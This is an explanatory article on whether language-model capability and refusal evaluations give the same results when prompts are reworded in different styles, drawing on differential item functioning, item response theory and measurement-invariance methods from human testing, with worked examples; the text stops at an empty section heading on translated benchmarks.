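# Are safety and capability evaluations of language models invariant to the surface style of prompts?

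## What would it mean for an evaluation to ignore writing style?

A language model is a program that responds to a text, called a prompt, with more text. An evaluation is a standardized test of the model, with a fixed set of prompts, a procedure for labeling each response, and a score that summarizes the labels. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators use them to judge what the model can do and what it will refuse to do. Evaluations usually include only one wording of each request, although people could write the same request in many ways. An evaluation is invariant to style if rewording its prompts, without changing what they ask for, would not change its results.

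### From prompt to score

An evaluation of ability is usually called a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a response as right only if its answer is identical to the one in the key. Test designers call the phenomenon the construct, meaning the ability or tendency they want to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the score is a proxy for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both benchmark scores and safety scores as such proxies, and lists sensitivity to the prompt as one thing that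 can weaken the link between proxy and construct.

For each item (one question or request), the evaluator sends the prompt, the model produces a response, and a grader labels it. The grader can be a person, a mechanical rule or another language model, which researchers call a judge. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, a model as judge in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, with some benchmarks using more than one method. The model's accuracy is the share of items labeled "correct".

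A refusal evaluation measures a tendency instead of an ability. It gives the model requests it should decline, such as requests for help with a crime, and a grader labels each response as a refusal or as help. A high refusal rate alone proves little, since a model that declined everything would score 100%. Evaluators therefore add harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how many the model wrongly declines, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports separate tests for harmful and harmless requests. The model rarely declined harmless requests, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

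Differences between models' scores can be small. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% on harmful requests for Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for the model before it. A style effect of 1.5 percentage points would be as large as that improvement.

### What counts as style

Surface style covers the features of a prompt that can change while the request stays the same. Take an invented arithmetic question in formal English:

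> A bakery sells rolls in boxes of twelve. Ms. Ortega purchases four boxes and gives nine of the rolls to a neighbor. How many rolls does she have left?

The same question might arrive as a text message:

> so the bakery sells rolls in boxes of 12, ms ortega buys 4 boxes n gives 9 of the rolls to a neighbor. how many does she have left??

The answer is 39 either way. Two versions of an item that differ only in surface style are parallel forms, and a whole test can have parallel forms too. The text message differs from the formal question in several ways, which the following table lists separately.

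| Layer | What changes | Example from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Layout, punctuation, numerals, labels and order of answer options | "twelve" becomes "12" |
| Wording | Choice of words and sentence structure | "How many rolls does she have left?" becomes "What number of rolls remains?" |
| Register | The variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, casual or technical | "purchases" becomes "picks up" |
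| Spelling | Regional conventions, abbreviations and typing errors | "neighbor" becomes "neighbour" |
| Dialect | The grammar and vocabulary of a community | In Singaporean English, "Now left how many rolls?" |

The borders are not sharp, and researchers draw them in different places. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) sort the rewrites in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* into social register (greetings, politeness, hedging), surface noise (spacing, punctuation, capitals) and structural rewriting (longer or shorter versions, questions turned into commands). Dialect needs its own category because a sentence in African American English or Singaporean English follows the grammar of its speakers, and it would be wrong to treat it as a damaged version of standard English. Dialect also seems to affect models differently, since *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports worse performance on dialect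 than on comparable noise.

Translation is the most extreme case that might still count as a change of style. A Spanish version of the bakery question makes the same request in almost entirely different words, but a model may answer it wrongly only because its Spanish is weak.

Whether a feature is merely style also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A spelling test cannot ignore spelling, and there is good reason to keep prompts in legal English when testing how well a model reads contracts. A rewrite meant to change only style can also easily change content. For example, replacing "five miles" with "five kilometres" changes the distance as well as the unit.

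For most evaluations, the reason to care about style is practical, because benchmark prompts are often written differently from what real users write. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, describe prominent benchmarks as highly formal, closer to standardized tests or technical documentation than to everyday conversation. In software engineering, *RealSWE* (2026) classifies 84.8% of the prompts in SWE-bench Verified and all of those in SWE-bench Pro as formal, and finds formality to be among the strongest differences between these prompts and real users' requests. In a sample of 1,000 real queries to a Danish search system, *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found that only 21.0% were well-formed sentences, while 40.4% were strings of keywords. Benchmarks also tend to use American conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*,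 searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries, and American conventions made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of what they found.

Some of this gap is in content. Most of the users' coding requests in *RealSWE* did little more than state the problem, while the benchmark prompts often included steps to reproduce a bug or details of the software environment. A model may do worse on the users' requests because they contain less information. This is a reason to build parallel forms that contain the same information, instead of comparing benchmark prompts with users' own requests.

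### Scores, rankings and single items

Suppose an evaluator gives a set of models two parallel forms of a test, one formal and one casual. "The results are the same" could mean that each model's average score is the same on both forms (score invariance), that the models rank in the same order (ranking invariance), or that each model gets the same items right (item-response invariance).

Invariance of the item response is the most demanding. If every model gets exactly the same items right on both forms, then the averages and the order must match too. The reverse does not hold. Here is one model's record on 100 items:

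| | Right on the casual form | Wrong on the casual form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the formal form | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong on the formal form | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 70% on both forms, so a report that gave only the averages would show no effect of style, even though 30 items changed. In general, if *b* items out of *n* turn from right to wrong and *c* turn from wrong to right, the score moves by (*c* − *b*)/*n*, while the share of changed items is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the score. At 70% on both forms, as many as 60 items in 100 could change without moving the average. At 98.76% on both forms, the maximum is about 2.5 in 100, so a score near 100% leaves much less room for hidden change.

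Real models behave like the model in the table, though usually less dramatically. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's answer to a question as originally worded with its most common answer across several wordings. The researchers turned off the randomness in how models choose words, because it can change the answer even when the prompt is identical. On a set of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.2% on both sets of answers, but the label changed on 9.7% of the problems. Among cases where accuracy stayed the same, the largest share of changed labels was 23.1%, for Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. That figure overstates how often answers switched between right and wrong, because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which the graders labelled "not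 attempted".

Rewording an evaluation's questions can lower models' scores without changing their ranking much. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in their original form and in five paraphrases. Most models did worse on the paraphrases, and on average models changed their answers between wordings on 15–30% of questions. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, was still above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of all pairs of models kept their order. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and closely matched models change places more easily than models that far apart. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes to a test, such as reordering the answer options,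 could shift a model by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

The kind of invariance an evaluator needs depends on the decision being made. A customer choosing between two models needs their ranking to stay the same when the prompt style changes. A regulator who requires a refusal rate of at least 95% needs the scores to stay the same, because every model could fall below 95% without the ranking changing. In a safety evaluation, the results on individual prompts also matter, because refusing a harmful request that the model used to fulfill does not undo the harm from fulfilling another that it used to refuse.

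Equal averages are also poor evidence that two forms measure the same construct. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from personality questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5. In one human sample, the average for each trait lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question also averages near the middle of the scale, and its average resembles the human ones for reasons unrelated to personality.

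Even for a single item, an evaluator must decide what has to stay the same when the prompt's style changes. Omar and colleagues compared the texts of responses on scales where 0 means no change. For GPT-5.4, the average change was 0.414 on a measure of shared words and phrases but only 0.056 on a measure of similar meaning, so much of the variation was harmless paraphrase. A model that answers a casual message casually may also be doing what its developers intended. For most purposes, the label should stay the same, meaning whether the answer is right or wrong, or whether the model refused or fulfilled the request. But a consistent model isn't necessarily a good one. Some of the weakest models that Lunardi and colleagues tested were among the most consistent, and their answers were consistently wrong.

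### Where a style effect can enter

A model gives the response *m*(*x*) to a prompt *x*, and a grader gives that response the label *g*(*m*(*x*)). The score is the average label over all items. If an evaluator rewrites *x* as *x′* and the label changes, the cause may lie in the prompt, the model or the grader.

A rewrite can alter the item itself. Some rewrites lose a fact or change the question, and researchers have checks for that. Truong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite passages in the styles of different imagined people, then had a model confirm that each new passage still contained the answer. Faghih and colleagues ran two automatic checks on their paraphrases and then asked people to judge about 1,250 pairs. Depending on the benchmark, the people agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. The other 2–8% is not trivial beside a flip rate of 10%.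 Difficulty is harder to check than meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a word problem in which someone had "five pen pals and stopped writing to two". The paraphrase included the phrase "the remaining 3", which left the final answer unchanged but removed one of the subtractions needed to reach it.

Most people expect a style effect to arise in the model, which is the only one of the three places where the effect tells us something about the model. When this happens, the model answers one prompt correctly and another wrongly, or declines one and fulfills the other, even though both make the same request at the same difficulty. To isolate this effect, Truong and colleagues also had every passage rewritten in plain Standard American English. A gap in results between the original and the plain rewrite suggests that rewriting itself did damage,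 while a gap between the plain rewrite and the styled one suggests an effect of style.

The grader can create a style effect even when the model's answers are equally good. Nayeem and Rafiei showed this without using a model. They took correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, changed only the spelling or the date or time format, and rescored them with the official rule. Exact-match accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points, but even a 36-point drop is a large error for a scoring rule. The score that gives partial credit for shared words fell less, to 77.2%. If a question in British spelling leads a model to answer in British spelling, a rule like this can mark the answer wrong, and an evaluator who looks only at the scores will attribute the error to the model.

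Regrading the same responses by hand exposes a faulty grader fairly quickly. It is much harder to tell whether the new style made an item more difficult or the model handles that style badly, because in both cases a right answer becomes a wrong one. Designers of school and admissions tests faced a version of this problem long before language models. They wanted to know whether an item was harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability, which they call differential item functioning.

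## How do test designers detect items that work differently for different groups?

Test designers who study differential item functioning (DIF) compare a focal group, which they suspect is at a disadvantage, with a reference group. The groups usually differ in sex, race or first language. Wallin and Huang (2026) note in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, that a group can also be an experimental condition. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats different ways of formatting a language model's prompts as groups.

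### Gaps in averages and gaps at equal ability

Suppose 75% of the reference group and 55% of the focal group answer an item correctly. The item may be unfair to the focal group, or that group may know less about the subject. Researchers call a real difference in ability between groups "impact". To separate impact from DIF, they compare people from the two groups who have the same ability.

In this invented example, 100 people from each group took each of two items. The table shows how many low scorers and high scorers on the whole test answered each item correctly.

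| | Reference, low scorers | Reference, high scorers | Focal, low scorers | Focal, high scorers | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 12 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 28 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 75% and 55% |
| Item 2 | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 65% and 45% |

The groups' averages differ by 20 points on both items, but only item 2 has DIF. On item 1, 40% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers answer correctly in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the reference group having more high scorers. On item 2, the groups have the same mix of low and high scorers, but the focal group does 20 points worse at each level.

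An item can also have DIF when both groups have the same average on it. If 90 of the 100 people in the focal group had been high scorers, and the group's high and low scorers had succeeded on item 2 at the same rates as before, the focal group would have averaged 65%, the same as the reference group.

In real tests, too, the raw gap between groups on an item can be a misleading measure of differential item functioning (DIF). Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* analyzes a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 women and 745 men. On one item the men led by 7.6 percentage points, but the difference was negligible and not statistically significant after Briggs matched people on their total scores. On another, the women led by only 3.1 points, but the matched difference was large enough to count as moderate DIF.

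### The response curve of an item

Test designers often use a model of how ability produces answers. In item response theory (IRT), a common one gives the probability *P* that a person answers an item correctly as

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The person's ability is *θ* (theta), usually on a scale where the reference group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

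A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the discrimination *a* is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two people much better. The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. More complex versions add a lower limit for guessing and an upper limit for carelessness. The lower limit matters in multiple-choice tests because a person guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time, however difficult the item is.

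An item without DIF has the same *a* and *b* in both groups, and therefore the same curve. If only the difficulty differs, one curve lies to the right of the other and one group has the advantage at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. In an example from the *DIF* entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, people of ability 0 have a 73% chance of success in the reference group and a 50% chance in the focal group. The formula gives these numbers if *a* = 1 and the difficulty is −1 for the reference group and 0 for the focal group.

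If the discrimination differs, the gap between the groups varies with ability, which is called non-uniform DIF. Briggs plots an item whose difficulty is 0 in both groups but whose discrimination is 1.5 in the reference group and 0.6 in the focal group. The reference group is more likely to succeed at one unit above average ability (82% against 65%) but less likely at one unit below (18% against 35%). A method that looks only for an average advantage could miss this difference. Wallin and Huang point out that one group may instead lead throughout the relevant range of abilities, but by a varying amount.

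### Testing with logistic regression

A simple way to test for both kinds of DIF, which Swaminathan and Rogers introduced in 1990, is to use a person's total score as an estimate of *θ* and fit a logistic regression to each item:

logit *P* = β₀ + β₁*θ* + β₂*G* + β₃*θG*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). *G* is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The last two terms are therefore zero for the reference group, which leaves the ordinary response curve with *a* = β₁ and *b* = −β₀/β₁.

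The coefficient β₂ shifts the focal group's log odds by the same amount at every ability, so it measures uniform DIF if β₃ is 0. The item is then harder for the focal group by −β₂/β₁. In Stata's example, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, so the item is one unit harder for the focal group. The coefficient β₃ changes the slope of the focal group's curve, so it measures non-uniform DIF. When β₃ is not 0, the groups' log odds differ by β₂ + β₃*θ* at ability *θ*, and the curves cross where that sum is 0.

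The researcher fits three versions of the regression: one with ability alone, one that adds β₂, and one that also adds β₃. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether each added term improves the fit by more than would be expected by chance. Briggs ran these tests on an item that 27.8% of the men and 16.4% of the women had answered correctly. Adding β₂ improved the fit by 18.5 on a chi-squared scale, and an improvement that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 times. Adding β₃ improved it by only 0.002. The item therefore had uniform DIF, with no sign of non-uniform DIF.

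### The Mantel-Haenszel test, worked by hand

The Mantel-Haenszel test, which began as a method in medical statistics, needs no regression. It sorts people into levels by total score, compares the groups within each level, and combines the comparisons. Item 2 from the first table had these results:

| | Reference, right | Reference, wrong | Focal, right | Focal, wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
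| Low scorers | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 2.67 |
| High scorers | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 3.86 |

Among low scorers, the odds of a right answer are 20 to 30 in the reference group and 10 to 40 in the focal group. The first odds are (20 × 40)/(30 × 10) = 2.67 times the second. Among high scorers, the ratio is (45 × 15)/(5 × 35) = 3.86. To get a common odds ratio, *α*, the method divides each product by the number of people at that level, which is 100 here, and adds the results before taking the ratio:

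*α* = (20 × 40/100 + 45 × 15/100) / (30 × 10/100 + 5 × 35/100) = 14.75/4.75 = 3.11

At equal scores, the odds of a right answer are about three times as high in the reference group as in the focal group. If a member of the reference group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a member of the focal group with the same score has about a 24% chance.

A significance test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. Without DIF, the reference group should have given about 15 of the 30 right answers among low scorers and 40 of the 80 among high scorers. It gave 20 and 45, which is 10 more than expected in total. The test statistic subtracts a correction of 0.5 from this excess, squares the result and divides by the variance, which gives 9.5²/9.34 = 9.66. Without DIF, a value at least this large would occur in about 2 of 1,000 tests.

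The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, converts the odds ratio to its own scale with the formula −2.35 ln(*α*). Item 2 gets −2.35 ln(3.11), or about −2.66, and the minus sign means that the item is more difficult for the focal group. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, which explains ETS's procedures, gives the rules for sorting items into three categories:

| Category | Rule |
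|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | Below 1.0 in absolute value, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, small to moderate DIF | All other items |
| C, the most DIF | At least 1.5 in absolute value, and significantly greater than 1.0 |

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the cut-offs into probabilities. If the reference group has a 50% chance of success on an item, matched members of the focal group have a 39% chance at the cut-off of −1.0 and a 35% chance at −1.5.

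Item 2 only just falls in category C. Its estimate is far beyond 1.5, but with 200 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.3 to −1.0. An estimate of −2.0 with the same margin of error would have missed category C, although it would still be a serious disadvantage for the focal group. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often fails to detect DIF even in large samples.

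Relying on statistical significance alone would flag too many items, because in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is significant. In Briggs's data, eight of the 31 items showed significant differences, but five of those differences were negligible and none reached category C. With 31 tests at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance even if no item worked differently between groups.

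Measures of DIF size can also disagree. The ETS formula has an equivalent in logistic regression, 2.35β₂, with the same cut-offs, but some researchers instead use the improvement in the regression's fit. Cichrová and colleagues compared such measures in 1,008 simulated settings, with 1,000 runs of each. When an item's difficulty differed by 0.6 units between groups of at least 500 people, the DIF was moderate or large by most measures but usually negligible by the one based on fit. A researcher could therefore make DIF look negligible by changing the measure.

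The Mantel-Haenszel test is also poor at detecting non-uniform DIF. If the reference group does better on the item among high scorers and the focal group does better among low scorers, the two differences may cancel out and leave *α* near 1. Logistic regression is the safer choice when the researcher doesn't know which kind of DIF to expect.

### Anchor items and the circularity problem

Both methods match people on their scores on the test being checked. If several items are unfair to the focal group, its members' scores understate their ability, and the researcher matches them with less able members of the reference group. Leaving the studied item out of the total score removes only that item's effect, so the other unfair items still distort the matching.

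Using IRT instead of total scores does not solve the problem. If every item has *a* = 1 and is easier for the focal group by 0.5 units of log odds, the group would give the same answers as if it had 0.5 units more ability and there were no DIF. No amount of data from the test can distinguish these two explanations.

Test designers resolve this by assuming that certain items, called anchor items, work the same way in both groups. The anchors fix a common scale of ability, and the designers then judge the other items on that scale. The choice of anchors can decide the result. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, where a positive number means that the item is easier for the focal group:

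| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Apparent DIF, with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

With item 5 as the anchor, three fair items appear strongly biased against the focal group and the most biased item appears fair. The focal group's estimated ability also rises by 0.8. Both rows of the table give exactly the same predicted responses, so the researcher could not detect the problem from the model's fit.

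A bad anchor does not change the relative differences between items. In both rows, item 5 favors the focal group by 0.8 more than item 1 does. At least one of the two items must therefore work differently in the two groups, but the researcher cannot tell which one from this difference alone.

When designers do not know which items are safe, they often try to find out by purification. In outline, they:

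1. match people on their total scores and test every item for DIF;
2. remove the flagged items from the score used for matching;
3. match people on the new score and test every item again, including those removed;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until two rounds in a row flag the same items.

Zieky describes ETS's version as having one preliminary round before the final analysis. Briggs's tutorial describes a more elaborate procedure, which keeps the flagged items in the test but gives each one a separate curve for each group. It then estimates everyone's ability again, using the unflagged items as anchors, and repeats the DIF tests.

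Whether purification helps depends on the pattern of DIF. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 conditions with different patterns of DIF, sample sizes and distributions of ability. When all the DIF favored one group, purification generally gave better results. When some items favored one group and some the other, the original score was already roughly fair to both, and purification usually made the results slightly worse. The researchers recommended purification when the pattern is unknown, because it never made the results much worse, whereas leaving it out sometimes did.

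The process can still settle on biased anchors, because each round depends on the anchors from the round before. One alternative chooses the ability scale on which total DIF is smallest. This works in the five-item example because three of the items have no DIF. If three of the five had instead favored the focal group by 0.6, the method would have treated those three as fair and the other two as biased. This method relies on an assumption about the pattern of DIF across the test instead of an assumption that particular items are fair.

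If every item is unfair to the focal group by the same amount, no method that uses only the test's own items can detect the unfairness. Parallel forms have the same problem, since a rewrite that makes every item harder by the same amount looks just like a loss of ability. Evidence from outside the test, such as performance on another test, might reveal the problem, but that evidence would also have to be fair.

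### From single items to whole questionnaires

Psychologists who design questionnaires usually check the whole instrument at once for a property called measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write it as *F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*), where *F* is the distribution of the responses *x*, *w* is the trait and *v* is any group within the population. This means that once we know a person's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their responses. For a single item, invariance is the absence of DIF.

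The usual way to test a questionnaire is multi-group factor analysis. It models the responses as

*x* = *τ* + Λ*η* + *ε*.

Here *x* is the list of a person's responses to all the items, and *η* (eta) is the person's level of the construct or constructs. The loadings Λ (capital lambda) are how much each response rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercepts *τ* (tau) are the expected responses when *η* is 0, and *ε* (epsilon) is whatever else affects the responses. The researcher fits the model to both groups, then requires more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups and checks whether the fit gets worse.

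| Level of invariance | What is equal in both groups | What the researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | The general structure, but not the scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings, Λ | How the construct varies with other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, *τ* | The groups' average levels of the construct |
| Partial | The loadings and intercepts of only some items | Estimated averages, if those items truly fix the scale |

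If configural invariance fails, the questionnaire may measure different constructs in the two groups, or the same construct with different items. Comparing the groups' scores is then impossible, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire.

Metric invariance means that one more unit of the construct has the same effect on the responses in both groups. When it holds, a researcher can compare, for example, how strongly anxiety varies with hours of sleep in each group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European social survey, lists covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients as comparable under metric invariance.

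Comparing group averages also requires scalar invariance, which means that item intercepts are equal across groups. Suppose an item about anxiety has a loading of 0.5 in both groups, but an intercept of 1.0 in one group and 1.4 in the other. People whose anxiety is 2 will average 1.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The second group looks more anxious, although the true levels are the same. Each additional unit of anxiety adds half a point in both groups, so metric invariance holds and only the comparison of averages is wrong.

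Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve with a long questionnaire. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the faulty items have different parameters in each group and uses the remaining items as anchors, so that the model's estimated group averages on the construct can be compared. Comparing raw totals is still unsafe, because they include the faulty items. Partial invariance also brings back the problem of anchors, because the researcher has to decide which items to hold equal. Approximate invariance avoids that choice by letting every item differ a little between the groups, but the researcher then has to assume how large the differences are likely to be.

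Whether the fit has become "worse" is partly a matter of convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a 2025 study of a questionnaire about young children's dental health, accepts a stricter model if the CFI, an index of fit, falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA, a measure of error, rises by no more than 0.015. The study also notes that researchers do not agree on the best indices or cut-offs.

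In factor analysis of items with categories such as right and wrong, loadings correspond to IRT discriminations, and thresholds, which take the place of intercepts, are related to IRT difficulties. A difference in difficulty alone therefore violates scalar invariance, while a difference in discrimination already violates metric invariance. When items have only two categories, the usual procedure cannot test metric invariance separately. For this reason, *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents*, which used items with two possible answers, went straight from testing configural invariance to testing scalar invariance.

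### DIF is not always bias

All these methods can show that an item works differently in two groups, but no statistic can show whether the item is unfair, because that depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Zieky imagines a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on total scores matches them mostly on algebra. If one group is better at geometry than its algebra scores suggest, the geometry questions will show DIF even though they are good questions about geometry.

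The same question can be fair in one test and unfair in another. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men of equal overall ability do. It would be fair in a licensing test for nurses if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge for people without medical training.

ETS therefore combines the statistics with human judgment. Its test developers choose items from category A where they can. They may use an item from category C only if the test's specifications require it, and they must document the reason and have another reviewer agree. If an item falls into category C after people take the test but before they get their scores, reviewers who did not work on the test examine it. If they judge that it may be unfair, ETS leaves it out of the scores.

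Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for the causes of DIF in the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics items from American school tests. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text, separately for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or English learners and other students. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF among items. They were most accurate for girls and boys and least accurate for Native American and White students, the pair with the least data.

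Many of the influential words came from the subjects the tests were meant to cover. "Narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with DIF favoring girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with DIF favoring boys. In the comparison of Black and White students, "multiplication" and "equation" were associated with DIF favoring Black students. Maeda and Lu suggest that much of the DIF reflects minor subtopics that the designers included on purpose. Among students with equal total scores, girls may do better on the writing items and boys on the others, but only the writing items are flagged because there are fewer of them.

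This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The words were only correlated with DIF, so removing "summarize" from a question might change nothing if the real cause is the task of summarizing. Some influential words, such as "a" and "for", looked like noise. Items containing the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favor White students, which is hard to explain by an intended subtopic, though a name may only indicate the kind of problem it appears in. The items also followed strict fairness guidelines, so blatant bias was probably rare from the start. A collection of unreviewed items might contain much more unfair DIF.

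Still, the results are a good reason not to delete flagged items automatically. Removing every item that favored girls would probably leave a test with less writing, and its scores would then measure a different construct.

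## What happens when these methods are applied to language models?

The methods for detecting DIF assume that two separate groups of people each take a test once. A language model can take the formal version of a test and then the casual version, with no memory of the first attempt. That makes the effect of style easier to measure in a model than in a student. But testing the same model twice also violates some assumptions behind the usual statistics, and existing models are nothing like a random sample of test-takers.

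### Responses in pairs

A student who answered the bakery question in formal English and then again as a text message would probably remember the answer, so designers of school tests compare different students, whom they first have to match on ability. Evaluators of language models can skip the matching because the same model answers both versions. Sühr and colleagues consider it an advantage over psychology that researchers can change one feature of a question and observe the effect on the same model.

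The significance test has to change too. The usual tests treat the answers in the two groups as independent, but a model that gets the formal version right will usually get the casual version right as well. In this invented example, 100 models take one item in both forms:

| | Right on the casual form | Wrong on the casual form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the formal form | 55 | 15 | 70 |
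| Wrong on the formal form | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In a test that treats the results as coming from 200 separate test-takers, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. An evaluator who used this test would probably dismiss the effect as noise. A paired test excludes the 80 models whose result stayed the same. If style had no effect, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

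### Few models, and many of them related

Dependence can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers often run the same model many times and treat each run as a separate test-taker. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists this as a common error called pseudoreplication. If each model is run *m* times and the correlation between runs of one model is *ρ*, then *n* responses carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent responses. With six models, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 120 responses carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. If every run of a model gave identical answers, they would carry only as much as six.

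Separate models can also be near copies of each other. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, listed about 4,500 models, but Sühr and colleagues note that many derive from very few original models. Ten adapted versions of one Llama model probably share most of its weaknesses.

It isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be. Test designers estimate an item's difficulty from a sample of some defined population, such as 17-year-olds in American schools. Nobody has defined the population of language models, and it changes with every release. Some researchers pick a few well-known models and others use thousands. An item's estimated difficulty therefore describes the models in the study and may be quite different for models released a year later.

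### A penalty on every item

DIF analysis treats a drop in scores shared by every item as lower ability, as it does with human groups, and detects only the effects specific to individual items. Giving the same model both forms makes it possible to measure the whole drop.

Here are five invented items that a model has a 73% chance of answering correctly in formal English:

| | Items 1 to 4 | Item 5 |
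|---|---|---|
| True penalty for casual style, in log odds | 0.4 each | 1.0 |
| DIF, with items 1 to 4 as anchors | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the chance of a right answer | 9 points each | 23 points |

The DIF analysis shows one faulty item and a "casual" group of slightly lower ability. A paired comparison shows that the same model's expected score fell from 73% to 62%. Unless the developer updated the model between the two forms, it did not become less able, so the whole fall must come from the change of prompt. The evaluator can see this without anchors or item response theory.

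DIF analysis is still useful for finding which items account for a fall in scores. If the penalty is 0.4 on almost every item and 1.0 on one, that one is worth examining. But an evaluator who ran only the DIF analysis could report that 80% of the items were free of DIF even though casual style had made all of them harder.

### A flawed test or a weak model?

Sühr and colleagues write that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. When prompts differ in style, the same statistic can have different causes. A model might answer the bakery question correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili because a translator turned "twelve" into "twenty", which is a fault in the item. The same result could occur with an accurate translation if the model cannot interpret the Swahili word for "box", which is a fault in the model.

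Fluent readers of the dialect or language can often tell these cases apart. If they misread the new version, the item needs repair. If they answer it as easily as the original and the grader marked the model's response correctly, the model has a real weakness with that style.

As in human testing, the purpose of the evaluation determines whether the weakness should count against the model. A researcher measuring mathematical reasoning can set aside errors that come from language, but a company that plans to offer the model as a tutor in Kenya has to count them, because they affect the answers its users will get.

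Removing items with DIF from a safety evaluation could do harm. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in formal English and 90% in casual English. An evaluator could make the two rates agree by deleting the requests on which they differ most. The remaining test would be closer to invariant, but it would lack the requests that show where the model's safeguards fail.

### Translated benchmarks

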